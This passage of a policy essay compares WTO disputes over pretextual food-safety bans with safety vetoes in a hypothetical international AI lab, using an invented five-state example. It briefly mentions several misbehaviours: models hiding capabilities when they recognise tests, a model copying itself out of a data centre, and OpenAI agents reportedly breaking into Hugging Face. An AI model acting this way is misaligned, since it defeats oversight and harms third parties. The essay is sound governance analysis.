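So far the calculation has put every measure into one of two groups, but some of the sincere measures may also have a protectionist motive. Suppose that 300 of the 800 are mixed in this way and that half of these fail the science test. The other 500 have only a health motive, and 90 of them fail. The total number of failures is still 400:

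- 160 are pretexts.
- 150 have both a health motive and a protectionist one.
- 90 have only a health motive.

An exporter could truthfully say that 78% of the failed measures had a protectionist motive, and the importing governments could truthfully reply that 60% had a sincere health motive. They would disagree only about what to call the measures that had both motives.

Asking whether the government would have acted without the protectionist motive does not always show whether its safety concern was sincere. In the imaginary ban on queen bees, if the vets' fear of the mite and the breeders' lobbying were each enough to produce the ban, it would have gone ahead without the lobbying. If the minister needed both, the ban would not have happened without the lobbying, even though officials sincerely believed in the danger in both cases.

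Lobbying can also create public fear of imports. Chang (2004) considers the danger of regulatory protectionism greatest when domestic industries promote or sustain such fears. Voters and ministers may then be sincere, and only the producers who alarmed them may be acting in bad faith. Chang thinks the ruling against Europe may have been a reasonable guard against this danger. A rule requiring evidence of a risk protects exporters even when nobody can trace where a fear began.

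A decision by several governments is even harder to interpret. Ministers from ten countries agreed on Europe's first hormone directive in 1981. One minister might have feared cancer, another might have wanted to reduce the beef surplus, and a third might have traded a vote for help on another issue. There was no single motive behind the directive for a tribunal to discover.

With a mixed measure, a tribunal can often do more by asking which parts the evidence supports. If inspections would control the mite, the government can keep the inspections and drop the ban. This preserves the protection the vets need and removes the part of the rule that served only the breeders.

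## How a safety veto in a joint AI lab differs from an import ban

Trade tribunals can spend years separating the justified part of a restriction from the rest. If a veto halted a training run, the members of a joint AI lab would have to do the same, probably within weeks and without an equivalent of the Codex standards to consult.

### Whether a joint lab exists in late 2026

The closest thing to a joint frontier lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris in December 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the founding states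 may also contribute up to 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 AI chips running all year, far fewer than the leading American companies use.

EFAI plans to look beyond today's language models, for example at models of the physical world. An advisory committee will help choose the lab's leaders and its first research topics. The founders do not appear to have said whether a member state could stop work on safety grounds.

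The vetoes are mostly hypothetical for now, since no lab that includes both the United States and China seems to be under negotiation. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United Arab Emirates and other American partners signed in November, is about protecting AI technology and supply chains. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes no plan to build AI together.

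### Who could block what in the written proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for a joint lab. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found the lab with eight allies: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the UK. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the eight allies would share 15%.

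A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could pass or block those alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Any four of the nine founders, or the United States alone, could therefore block a deployment. But starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the allies could not vote one down.

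The draft treaty that accompanies the plan leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. The plan sets aside 23% of the shares for later investors, including companies, which get no votes. If companies bought all of these shares and the count ignored them, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes. That is just over two-thirds, so without the founders' requirement it could make even major decisions alone.

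The founders' leaders would also all have access to kill switches in the lab's data centres, giving them another way to stop work. Forethought includes the switches in case the United States tries to seize the project. If each government could use them without the others' consent, every founder would have a veto it could use without giving a reason.

The plan is inspired by Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's 1964 agreement limited obstruction. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed support from allies holding another 12.5%. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%.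 European governments could therefore delay a launch for two months, but could not block it permanently if those three countries sided with the United States.

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is quite different from a joint lab. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. This is a strict limit. If EFAI's chips matched Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, the promised processor time would allow about 140 times that many operations every year.

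Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Either could refuse, and the treaty article that gives them this power does not require them to say why. The United States and China would also sit on an executive council, where each could veto any decision of the treaty's technical body. In an emergency the head of that body could tighten some limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

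Another scheme would put the rules into the chips themselves. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that refuse to run prohibited computations. A small group of major states, the approvers, would all have to sign each update to the rules. Each update would expire after a few months, and the chips would lock if the rules weren't renewed. A single approver could therefore threaten to lock the chips by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when members disagree. The chips could also fall back on a restrictive baseline that always permits small computations, but they think this would be hard to build into early versions.

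*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each new stage of a model's development. The team would have no veto. The work could continue only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts voted for it.

| Proposal | Who could block a training run | Who could block a stricter safety rule |
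|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The United States | The United States, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Scher and colleagues | American or Chinese inspectors | The United States or China |
| Aarne and Petrie | No single state, if a majority can extend rules that permit the run | Any approver |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A large enough minority of the board | Half the board, for changes to reporting rules |

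### What a member could gain from a false objection

A member might use its veto to gain time for its own AI programme. Suppose the programme is nine months behind the joint lab, and a veto delays the lab by six. If the programme continues at the same speed, it will be only three months behind. Forethought would have members promise not to run frontier training outside the lab, which would remove this motive if the others could detect cheating. A member with a secret programme would have an even stronger reason to object.

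Other members might use an objection to bargain for more computing time or a contract for a national company. Five European governments similarly used their votes on genetically modified crops to get labelling rules. However, bargaining isn't always a sign of bad faith. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage if states used it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

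A member could also object to a model's release to keep a capability from a rival. A model that is good at finding software flaws is worth most to the country with the best cyber forces, so a weaker member might prefer that nobody had it. The strongest member can do this too. Under the Forethought plan, the United States could block the release of a model to its allies on safety grounds while the American company that built it kept using it internally.

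An ally that raised a false objection would lose only a little money by delaying a project it helped pay for. The eight allies in the Forethought plan would own less than 2% each on average, so if a delay cost the lab $1 billion, a typical ally would lose about $19 million and the United States $520 million. As with Europe's hormone ban, the objector would bear some of the cost, but too little to prove that it is sincere.

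### One level of safety for everybody

Australia can choose an almost zero level of risk for its trout without making New Zealand do the same. The members of a joint lab cannot each choose their own level, because they would all be exposed to the same model.

If every member can veto new work, the most cautious one decides for all of them. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, every approver must instead agree to a new restriction, so, as they point out, the most risk-tolerant approver sets the limit.

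A tribunal can respect Australia's caution because Australians bear much of the burden. The members of a joint lab have less reason to defer to one cautious government, since they share the burden of its caution. A sincere government that is unusually worried will therefore look more obstructive in a lab than in a trade dispute. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how much risk to accept. A government that objected to a training run would then have to argue that the run exceeds the agreed limit, not just that it would prefer less risk.

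### Risk assessment without settled methods

Scientists had about two centuries of experience with fire blight when they told a WTO panel that Japan's apple rules went too far. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that no well-established methods exist for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts disagree enormously about how likely they are. Her risk monitoring team would still have to estimate the risk numerically, and a second, equally honest team might produce an estimate a hundred times larger.

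The lack of authoritative risk assessments mostly helps an objector acting in bad faith. A lab member would seldom face an assessment as authoritative as the European ones that undercut the national crop bans, so it could truthfully say that the evidence was insufficient under a rule like Article 5.7. If the lab instead demanded the kind of risk assessment that Europe failed to produce in 1998, sincere objectors would fail as well as those acting in bad faith, and the failure would reveal little about why they objected.

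The gap is wider for some dangers than for others. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a copy of a well-defended network, but they cannot easily test whether a much more capable model would turn against its operators. Reassuring results are also not always conclusive, because a model may be able to recognise a test and hide what it can do. Both sincere and insincere members could give that reason for rejecting a good result.

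The burden of proof also falls on the complainant at the WTO, but in a joint lab it may fall on the developers. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. She doubts that anyone can yet write a complete one for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. Requiring a safety case may well be the right policy for a dangerous technology, but a member looking for an excuse to use its veto could nearly always find a real gap in the developers' case.

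### Harm that nobody can undo

EC–Hormones allows for caution about irreversible harm, which could justify almost anything in AI. Suppose a month's delay costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so nobody can show that the delay is excessive.

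But the members can still ask whether the particular step is reversible. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the lab cannot take them back. A postponed training run can still start next month. Other things being equal, an objection to publishing the weights is therefore easier to believe than an objection to a small experiment on a closed network. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible.

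The distinction is imperfect, because a very capable model might copy itself out of the data centre before its training ends. Waiting can also do permanent damage if it lets a less careful developer outside the lab take the lead.

### Evidence that members keep secret

A lab would have stronger reasons for secrecy than the United States and Canada had when they withheld their studies of the hormone MGA. A test showing that a model can help design a weapon may contain part of the design, and a warning that spies plan to steal the model may reveal who supplied the information. A member could therefore claim to have alarming evidence that it cannot show anyone.

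Secrecy can also work against a sincere objector, because the company that trains the model holds most of the relevant data and its home government may prefer not to share them. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this. Staff of the technical body could examine all the code and data for a training run under supervision, and inspectors could not remove anything from the site. The staff could also ask for more documents, which creates another possible motive for a false objection. A government with friends on the staff might object in order to learn how a rival trains its models.

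Safety claims would be easier to check in a joint lab than in a trade dispute because all members could, in principle, test the same model in the same data centre. If one member reported a dangerous result, the others could ask to see the test repeated. The objector could refuse only by claiming that even its partners must not see the test, and it would lose their trust if it made that claim often.

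### Delay as the prize

Farmers protected by an import ban lose that benefit when the ban ends. But if an objector's AI programme catches up during a six-month veto, it keeps that gain after the veto is lifted, even if a ruling in the seventh month goes against the objector.

Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during very rapid AI progress. A pause that long would be just as valuable to a member that wanted to catch up.

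A time limit, such as Intelsat's 60 days, caps what a member can gain from a false objection, but it also puts pressure on a sincere member whose tests need 90 days. The limit should probably depend on how long the necessary tests take, and the objector should not be the only one to estimate that.

Hastings-Woodhouse deals with the same trade-off inside a single project. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, but she recognises that someone might use a safety concern as a pretext for sabotage. She would therefore require senior staff to approve any halt longer than an hour. A false alarm would then waste an hour of computing, a small loss compared with making a junior engineer who notices something frightening wait for permission to stop the run. A halt by a member state would usually last much longer, so the other members would have more reason to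 ask for its evidence.

### How "cannot rule out" would fare under the hormones ruling

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, August 2026). OpenAI classified the model at that level on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026).

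Taken literally, "cannot rule out" fails under EC–Hormones, because doubt that science can never remove does not justify a ban. For example, nobody can rule out that broccoli will one day turn out to be dangerous, but a government could not ban it for that reason.

But OpenAI was talking about one model and one kind of capability. If its testers had seen Astra come close to the critical level and could not tell whether it had reached it, the risk was identifiable even though its size was uncertain. The test for food requires only the "potential" for harm, and such results might satisfy it. The stricter test for pests would also require an estimate of how likely someone was to misuse the model and how much damage would follow. Under either test, a panel would base its decision on the evidence behind the phrase.

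Under a strict reading, OpenAI would have needed proof before acting, and it might have continued for more than three weeks to work under its old controls on a model that it later placed in its most dangerous category. But this is only one case, and OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. Warnings also get less attention when nothing happens than when they seem to come true.

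OpenAI was delaying its own flagship product, which makes its concern easier to believe, although a company can also gain publicity by calling its model dangerous. Suppose a member of a joint lab had given the same warning, based on the same evidence, about a model that its rival was eager to deploy. The evidence would justify the same precautions. The other members would have much more reason to question the motive, but they would be wrong to ignore the warning because of who gave it.

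### Scrutiny of vetoes but not of approvals

Under WTO law, countries can challenge a safety measure only for being too strict. In the hormones case, Europe's lenient treatment of the pig drug carbadox was used as evidence against its strictness on beef, but nobody could have asked the panel to order a ban on carbadox. This makes sense in a trade treaty, because when a government lets its citizens eat something dangerous, most of the harm stays in that country and the exporters who sell there have no reason to complain.

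In a joint lab, a careless approval endangers every member, including those that voted against it. Members may also have bad reasons for calling a model safe, such as wanting to use it before a rival catches up or hosting the company that will profit from it. A government could gain as much from falsely calling a model safe as from falsely calling it dangerous, and the false assurance could do far more damage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying behaviour, but the United States or China could veto the pause.

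A lab that copied the WTO and reviewed only vetoes would also give representatives who were unsure a good reason to approve. A representative who objected could expect an inquiry into the evidence and perhaps into their government's motives, while one who approved would face no inquiry.

The risk monitoring team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would partly correct this, because it would estimate the danger before every major stage, whether or not anyone had objected. Its estimates might be unreliable, but a member that voted to continue after a high estimate would still need to explain its vote, as would a member that voted to stop after a low one.

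## Tests for a pretextual safety veto, worked through an example

The food and plant health disputes suggest seven tests that members of a joint AI lab could apply to a safety veto. No AI lab has tried these tests, so the example below uses an invented case.

Five states (Arvenia, Brovia, Corland, Delmark and Estovia) run a joint lab in Brovia, and any of them can veto a training run on safety grounds. In January the lab's staff propose a four-month run to produce a model that helps scientists design vaccines. They would train it on a large collection of biology papers and laboratory protocols. The weights would stay in the data centre, and the members would vote separately on any release.

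At the vote on 20 February, Corland vetoes the run and says the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Corland's largest AI company is training a similar model on similar data and is about five months behind the lab. Corland's ministers want the company to catch up, and they cited biological weapons because nobody could call the subject trivial. The other four governments may suspect this, but they have no proof.

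### A named hazard and a pathway to harm

The other members should first ask what could go wrong and by what steps, as the panel did with Japan's apples. For a biological weapon, the model would have to learn something dangerous, someone with bad intentions would have to get access to the model, and it would have to help that person past a step where they would otherwise fail. The person would still need materials and equipment. The objector should say which of these steps it has evidence for and which it is guessing at. The members would need this account in writing, along with test results from earlier models and the lab's security plan.

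Corland does well here. Its biologists describe every step and cite tests of the lab's previous model. The weights would stay in the data centre, so the biologists argue that spies might steal them, which is plausible. But any government that can hire good biologists could write a file like this, so passing the test is weak evidence about motive.

If the members insisted on a complete pathway to harm, they would reject some of the most worrying objections. Suppose testers notice that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, and they can't explain why. The testers could not describe the steps from there to a disaster, but they would be right to want to stop and investigate.

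### Reasons and evidence filed before the vote

Europe defended its hormone ban with research it commissioned years after imposing the ban. A lab can discourage this by asking what reasons and evidence a member had when it voted, and by requiring the member to file them before the vote in an archive that nobody can edit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what AI agents do during training. The same technology would work for governments' filings.

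Corland files 40 pages three days before the vote, so it passes this test. The archive does not contain the instructions its ministers gave the biologists, because those never left the ministry. A government can therefore pass with a pretextual veto just by preparing its documents before the vote.

A sincere member that learned of a danger the night before the vote would wrongly fail the test. The lab could let such a member object at once and file its evidence within 14 days. Reviewers might examine late evidence more closely, but they shouldn't ignore it.

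### The same standard in the objector's own labs

Corland has done nothing to stop its own company. If training on these protocols is too dangerous in Brovia, it is probably too dangerous in Corland. To compare the two runs, the members would need to know what data, computing power and security the company uses, and what Corland's regulators have decided about it.

Corland replies that its company's model is smaller and its data centre more secure, but it won't release the records, which it says are commercial secrets. They may be, since the company competes with the lab. An outside evaluator could inspect the records without passing them on, and if Corland refused that too, its explanation would be much harder to believe.

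Corland could try to defeat the test by pausing its company during a month when the company was waiting for new chips anyway, or by moving the work abroad. But a real pause would lose Corland the time it is trying to gain, so this test is harder to cheat on than the first two.

A sincere government could still fail this test if its safety ministry believes in the danger but has no legal power over private companies. In that case, the members should ask whether the ministry has sought that power or at least asked the company to stop.

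### A reply to each less restrictive safeguard

The lab's engineers propose three alternatives to a veto. The lab could remove the most dangerous protocols from the training data, or keep the weights on a network with no internet connection. It could also stop the run at four points to test what the model knows about weapons, and continue only if the results stayed below an agreed limit. Corland has to explain why each alternative would leave too much risk. To judge its explanations, the members need the engineers' evidence that the safeguards work and a statement of how much risk the lab has agreed to accept.

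Corland says that filtering would miss some protocols and that no network is perfectly secure, although its own company relies on one. It does not mention the test stops. A better-advised government would have written a paragraph rejecting all three safeguards or, like Korea, set a safety goal too vague for any safeguard to meet.

This test is hard on small states. A government with a handful of AI officials can't assess the design of a secure network, and lab managers who wanted to wear that government down could propose 30 safeguards instead of three. The lab should limit the number of proposals and lend engineers to the objecting state to help it reply.

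### An expiry date and the evidence that would lift the veto

Corland wants a renewable six-month halt and says it will withdraw its objection once the scientific community agrees that the model is safe. The lab's testers think they could train a small model on the same data and check it for dangerous knowledge in six weeks. Corland is asking for more than four times as long as the testers think they need, and its condition for lifting the veto does not describe a result that anyone could produce. The members can see both problems from the testers' schedule and Corland's written condition alone.

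Corland could have hidden its aim better by demanding a difficult test that really takes six months, or by finding a new reason when the first veto ran out. Requiring a second member to support any renewal would make this harder.

Some sincere objectors can't say what evidence would reassure them, because they fear an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure. They can still describe the missing test and accept a date for reviewing progress.

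### Timing against outside disputes

Ten days before the vote, Corland and Brovia began to quarrel over a tax on chip exports. The test results that Corland cites date from October, and in November it relied on similar data to approve a smaller run. So Corland's relations with Brovia had changed since it last voted yes, but the evidence of danger had not. To make this comparison, the lab needs a dated log of safety results, each member's earlier votes, and a list of outside disputes, including those that led to no veto.

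The other members would probably conclude that Corland is retaliating over the tax. They would be right that the veto is a pretext but wrong about Corland's motive, and they might spend weeks negotiating over a tax that has nothing to do with the veto.

Corland could have avoided suspicion by objecting in November as well, but a sincere objector often can't choose when to object. If each pair of members has a serious dispute 10% of the time, and the disputes are independent, a member with four partners will be in at least one dispute about 34% of the time, so about a third of sincere objections would coincide with a dispute.

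### Review by experts without ties to either side

Reviewers with no stake in the outcome should judge whether the evidence reasonably supports the veto. As in the second hormones case, they need not agree with the objector. The reviewers must have access to the evidence, and both sides must know each reviewer's employers, funding, investments and past work on the model.

Few people have the right experience and no ties to a leading developer. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the candidates for its scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI's work. None of this is improper, but it suggests that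 most people who understand these models well have worked with a leading developer. Biosecurity specialists from outside the industry would have fewer ties, but someone would have to explain the model to them.

In the example, three reviewers agree that the danger is real. They support the test stops but not a six-month halt. Corland could have challenged every candidate reviewer's independence until none was left, or funded sympathetic scientists years earlier. Reviewers would also probably reject a sincere objection if its best evidence came from a spy whom the objector could not name.

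### A sincere objector with a thin file

Now suppose Corland votes yes and Estovia vetoes the run. Estovia has no AI company and only four officials who work on AI. One of them, a former virologist, tried the lab's previous model the evening before the vote. It corrected a protocol mistake that she thought only a specialist would notice. She is frightened, but her only evidence is one transcript. Estovia files two pages the day after the vote.

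| Test | Corland | Estovia |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and pathway | Describes every step, with some evidence | Can't say how anyone would get the model |
| Filed before the vote | Yes, three days before | No, one day after |
| Same standard at home | Leaves its own company alone | Has no company to restrict |
| Milder safeguards | Rejects two and ignores the third | Can't assess two but accepts the test stops |
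| Expiry | Six months, with a condition nobody can meet | No date, only "until someone has checked" |
| Timing | Tax dispute with Brovia | Fishing dispute with Brovia |
| Independent experts | Support the test stops, not the halt | Support two weeks of tests, not an open-ended halt |

Corland clearly passes two tests and Estovia passes one, so members who simply counted passes would trust the wrong government. Estovia failed on the pathway, the filing date and the expiry date because it had only four officials and one evening, so these failures should not count as three separate signs of bad faith. Most of these tests also depend on paperwork, which a rich government can pay to have done well.

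The replies to the safeguards are more revealing. Estovia accepts the test stops because they would deal with what it fears. Corland can't accept anything that lets the run start on time, because it wants the delay itself. The other members could therefore learn a lot by offering to have outside testers examine the model for two weeks and to have the lab lend the objector two engineers to improve its file. Estovia would be relieved, while Corland would have to refuse, or accept and then find a new objection when the testers found no problem. A second objection would prove little, since careful people do notice second problems, but a third and a fourth would be hard to explain.

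### Who decides, and whether work waits

The objector should not judge its own veto, and neither should the lab's managers, who want to start the run. The other governments also have an interest in the result. The five members could agree on a list of nine reviewers before any dispute arises, and each could strike off one name. At least four would remain, and the lab could draw three of them by lot. The reviewers would decide only whether the evidence supports a halt, milder safeguards or neither.

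A government accused of breaking WTO rules can usually keep its restriction until the case ends. If a veto in a joint lab also stayed in force during review, Corland could gain time by slowing the review. But if the run continued during the review, a correct warning might be upheld too late. A compromise is to pause the disputed run for up to 30 days and allow less dangerous work in the meantime.

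OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that attack and the warning about Astra as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on hold while it did smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI also expected its staff to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false.

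After another incident that September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A leading developer can evidently survive halts of this length. But OpenAI chose its halts and could end them, and it might be less patient with one imposed by a rival's government.

A 30-day wait would give Corland a fifth of the five-month delay it wants. But if each of the five members could start a new 30-day wait in turn, they could delay the run by 150 days, the full five months. The limit should therefore apply to the run as a whole, not to each objection, unless someone brings new evidence.

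The lab could also remove most of the benefit of a pretextual veto by requiring an objector to stop comparable work at home for as long as the joint run waits. Corland's company would then be no closer to catching up. A government that sincerely feared the model should want its own company to stop anyway. The rule would require inspections, and some governments lack the legal power to stop a company. Nor would it restrain a member that has no AI company and is using its veto to bargain for something else.

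### Why "unsupported" may be safer than "bad faith"

Suppose the reviewers reject both vetoes. To let the run start, they only need to find that the evidence does not support a halt. They don't need to decide whether Corland acted in bad faith. If they said it did, they would be guessing, and the same reasoning might lead them to say so about Estovia.

An "unsupported" finding also lets the partners change their minds later. If the virologist later collected 50 transcripts, Estovia could come back with stronger evidence, which would be awkward if its partners had called it a liar. More importantly, officials who expected that accusation might not report the first transcript at all.

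The drawback is that Corland could keep filing unsupported objections with little consequence. If a member filed three in two years, the lab could take away its right to an automatic halt but still let it object and ask for tests. Even this would sometimes punish a government that was sincere but unusually cautious. The reviewers should use the term "bad faith" only when they have direct evidence, such as forged test results or a written order to invent a danger.

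People inside the lab need protection too, because they often see the evidence first. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. OpenAI said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

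An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. But the dispute shows why a joint lab should write down in advance what its staff may tell reviewers. Otherwise a member that wanted to weaken an objection could accuse the employee who gave evidence for it of leaking.

### The same questions for approvals

Brovia hosts the data centre and will earn $200 million from the run. It votes yes and gives two paragraphs of reasons, which do not mention biological weapons. If the lab reviewed only vetoes, nobody would ask Brovia to explain its vote.

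The seven questions need little adjustment to test a government that votes to approve a run. Which hazards did it consider? What evidence did it file before voting? Would it allow the same run in one of its own cities, under its own regulators? Why did it reject each stricter safeguard? Which test result would make it withdraw its approval, and by what date will it review the decision? Did it change its mind just after winning a contract? Would independent experts agree that its evidence supports going ahead?

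A sincere vote can also fail these tests. Estovia might approve a routine run without a safety file of its own because it trusts the lab's staff and has nobody free to write one. The lab could let a member adopt the developers' safety file as its own, as long as outside reviewers have checked it.

The run can start if a veto is unsupported, but if every approval is unsupported, it should wait until someone has explained why it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) would have developers give that explanation before they build a system as well as before they release it.

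OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its own perplexity figures with internal code, and its chief scientist accepts that they are hard to compare between labs. A government could therefore approve a run on the grounds that the model was below the limit, and independent reviewers couldn't check whether it was.

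### Safety cases in practice

A safety case resembles the file that an approving member would need. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

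Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists these managers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. The guidelines also call for written dissents before a run, which would create a dated record of an objector's reasons.

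These rules cover the hazard, the early filing and some of the safeguards. They have no equivalent of the tests for consistency at home or for outside disputes, but a single company has less need of those. All three managers work for the same employer and presumably benefit if its next model succeeds, so a false approval is a greater danger than a false veto. In a joint lab, a false veto is dangerous too, because a member may own a rival company.

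By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear when either body is required to do so.

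### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's work on the same terms as employees (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not give evaluators employee-level access.

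Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. A joint lab with a team like this could review a veto faster, and the 30-day halt might shrink to ten days, because the reviewers would already know the model.

Apollo's terms also suggest a way to handle secret evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Reviewers in a joint lab could likewise report that Corland had refused to show its company's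 records, and explain how much this weakened Corland's case.

Evaluators who stay for years may grow attached to the lab or to their past judgments of its models. If they had called the previous model safe, they would be poor judges of Estovia's transcript, for the same reason that two experts were poor judges of Europe's hormone research. The lab would need a second group to review challenges to the evaluators' own work.

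### The case for binding vetoes

*DIAL E FOR ETHICAL ENFORCEMENT* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics reviews fail when nobody has the power to act on them. It is mainly about military uses of AI. An institution that refuses military money loses out to one that accepts it, and writing down that it has considered the risks can become a substitute for changing its decision. The same could happen with a safety case, because a company could write a thorough one and start the run regardless.

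A simple mathematical model illustrates the argument. If responsibility is spread over *n* people, each of whom coordinates with probability *α*, the share that anyone can enforce is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default values of six people and 0.95, this is about 13%. With a veto, the share is 100% by assumption, so the model doesn't derive the improvement. It also has no term for a veto cast in bad faith.

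Sahoo and colleagues' practical safeguards are more useful. In their example of a university committee, a veto needs five of eight votes and one of several triggers defined in advance. The committee must decide within 30 days, publish its reasons and review each veto every year. Researchers can appeal to a separate board. Sahoo and colleagues admit that governments could still capture such a committee and use it to suppress inconvenient research, but they reply that the alternative is no control at all. That reply is too simple, because some companies now give their own managers vetoes.

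The five-vote rule would stop Corland from blocking the run alone, but it would also stop Estovia unless the virologist could persuade four others with a single transcript. Giving reasons publicly would also be risky when the evidence might help someone build a weapon.

In any case, their veto covers only the transfer and use of research, so it would not apply to the training run in Brovia. The members would have to wait for the vote on releasing the model. That might be soon enough if the main danger is misuse by outsiders and nobody steals the weights first. It would be too late if the danger is that the model escapes during training.
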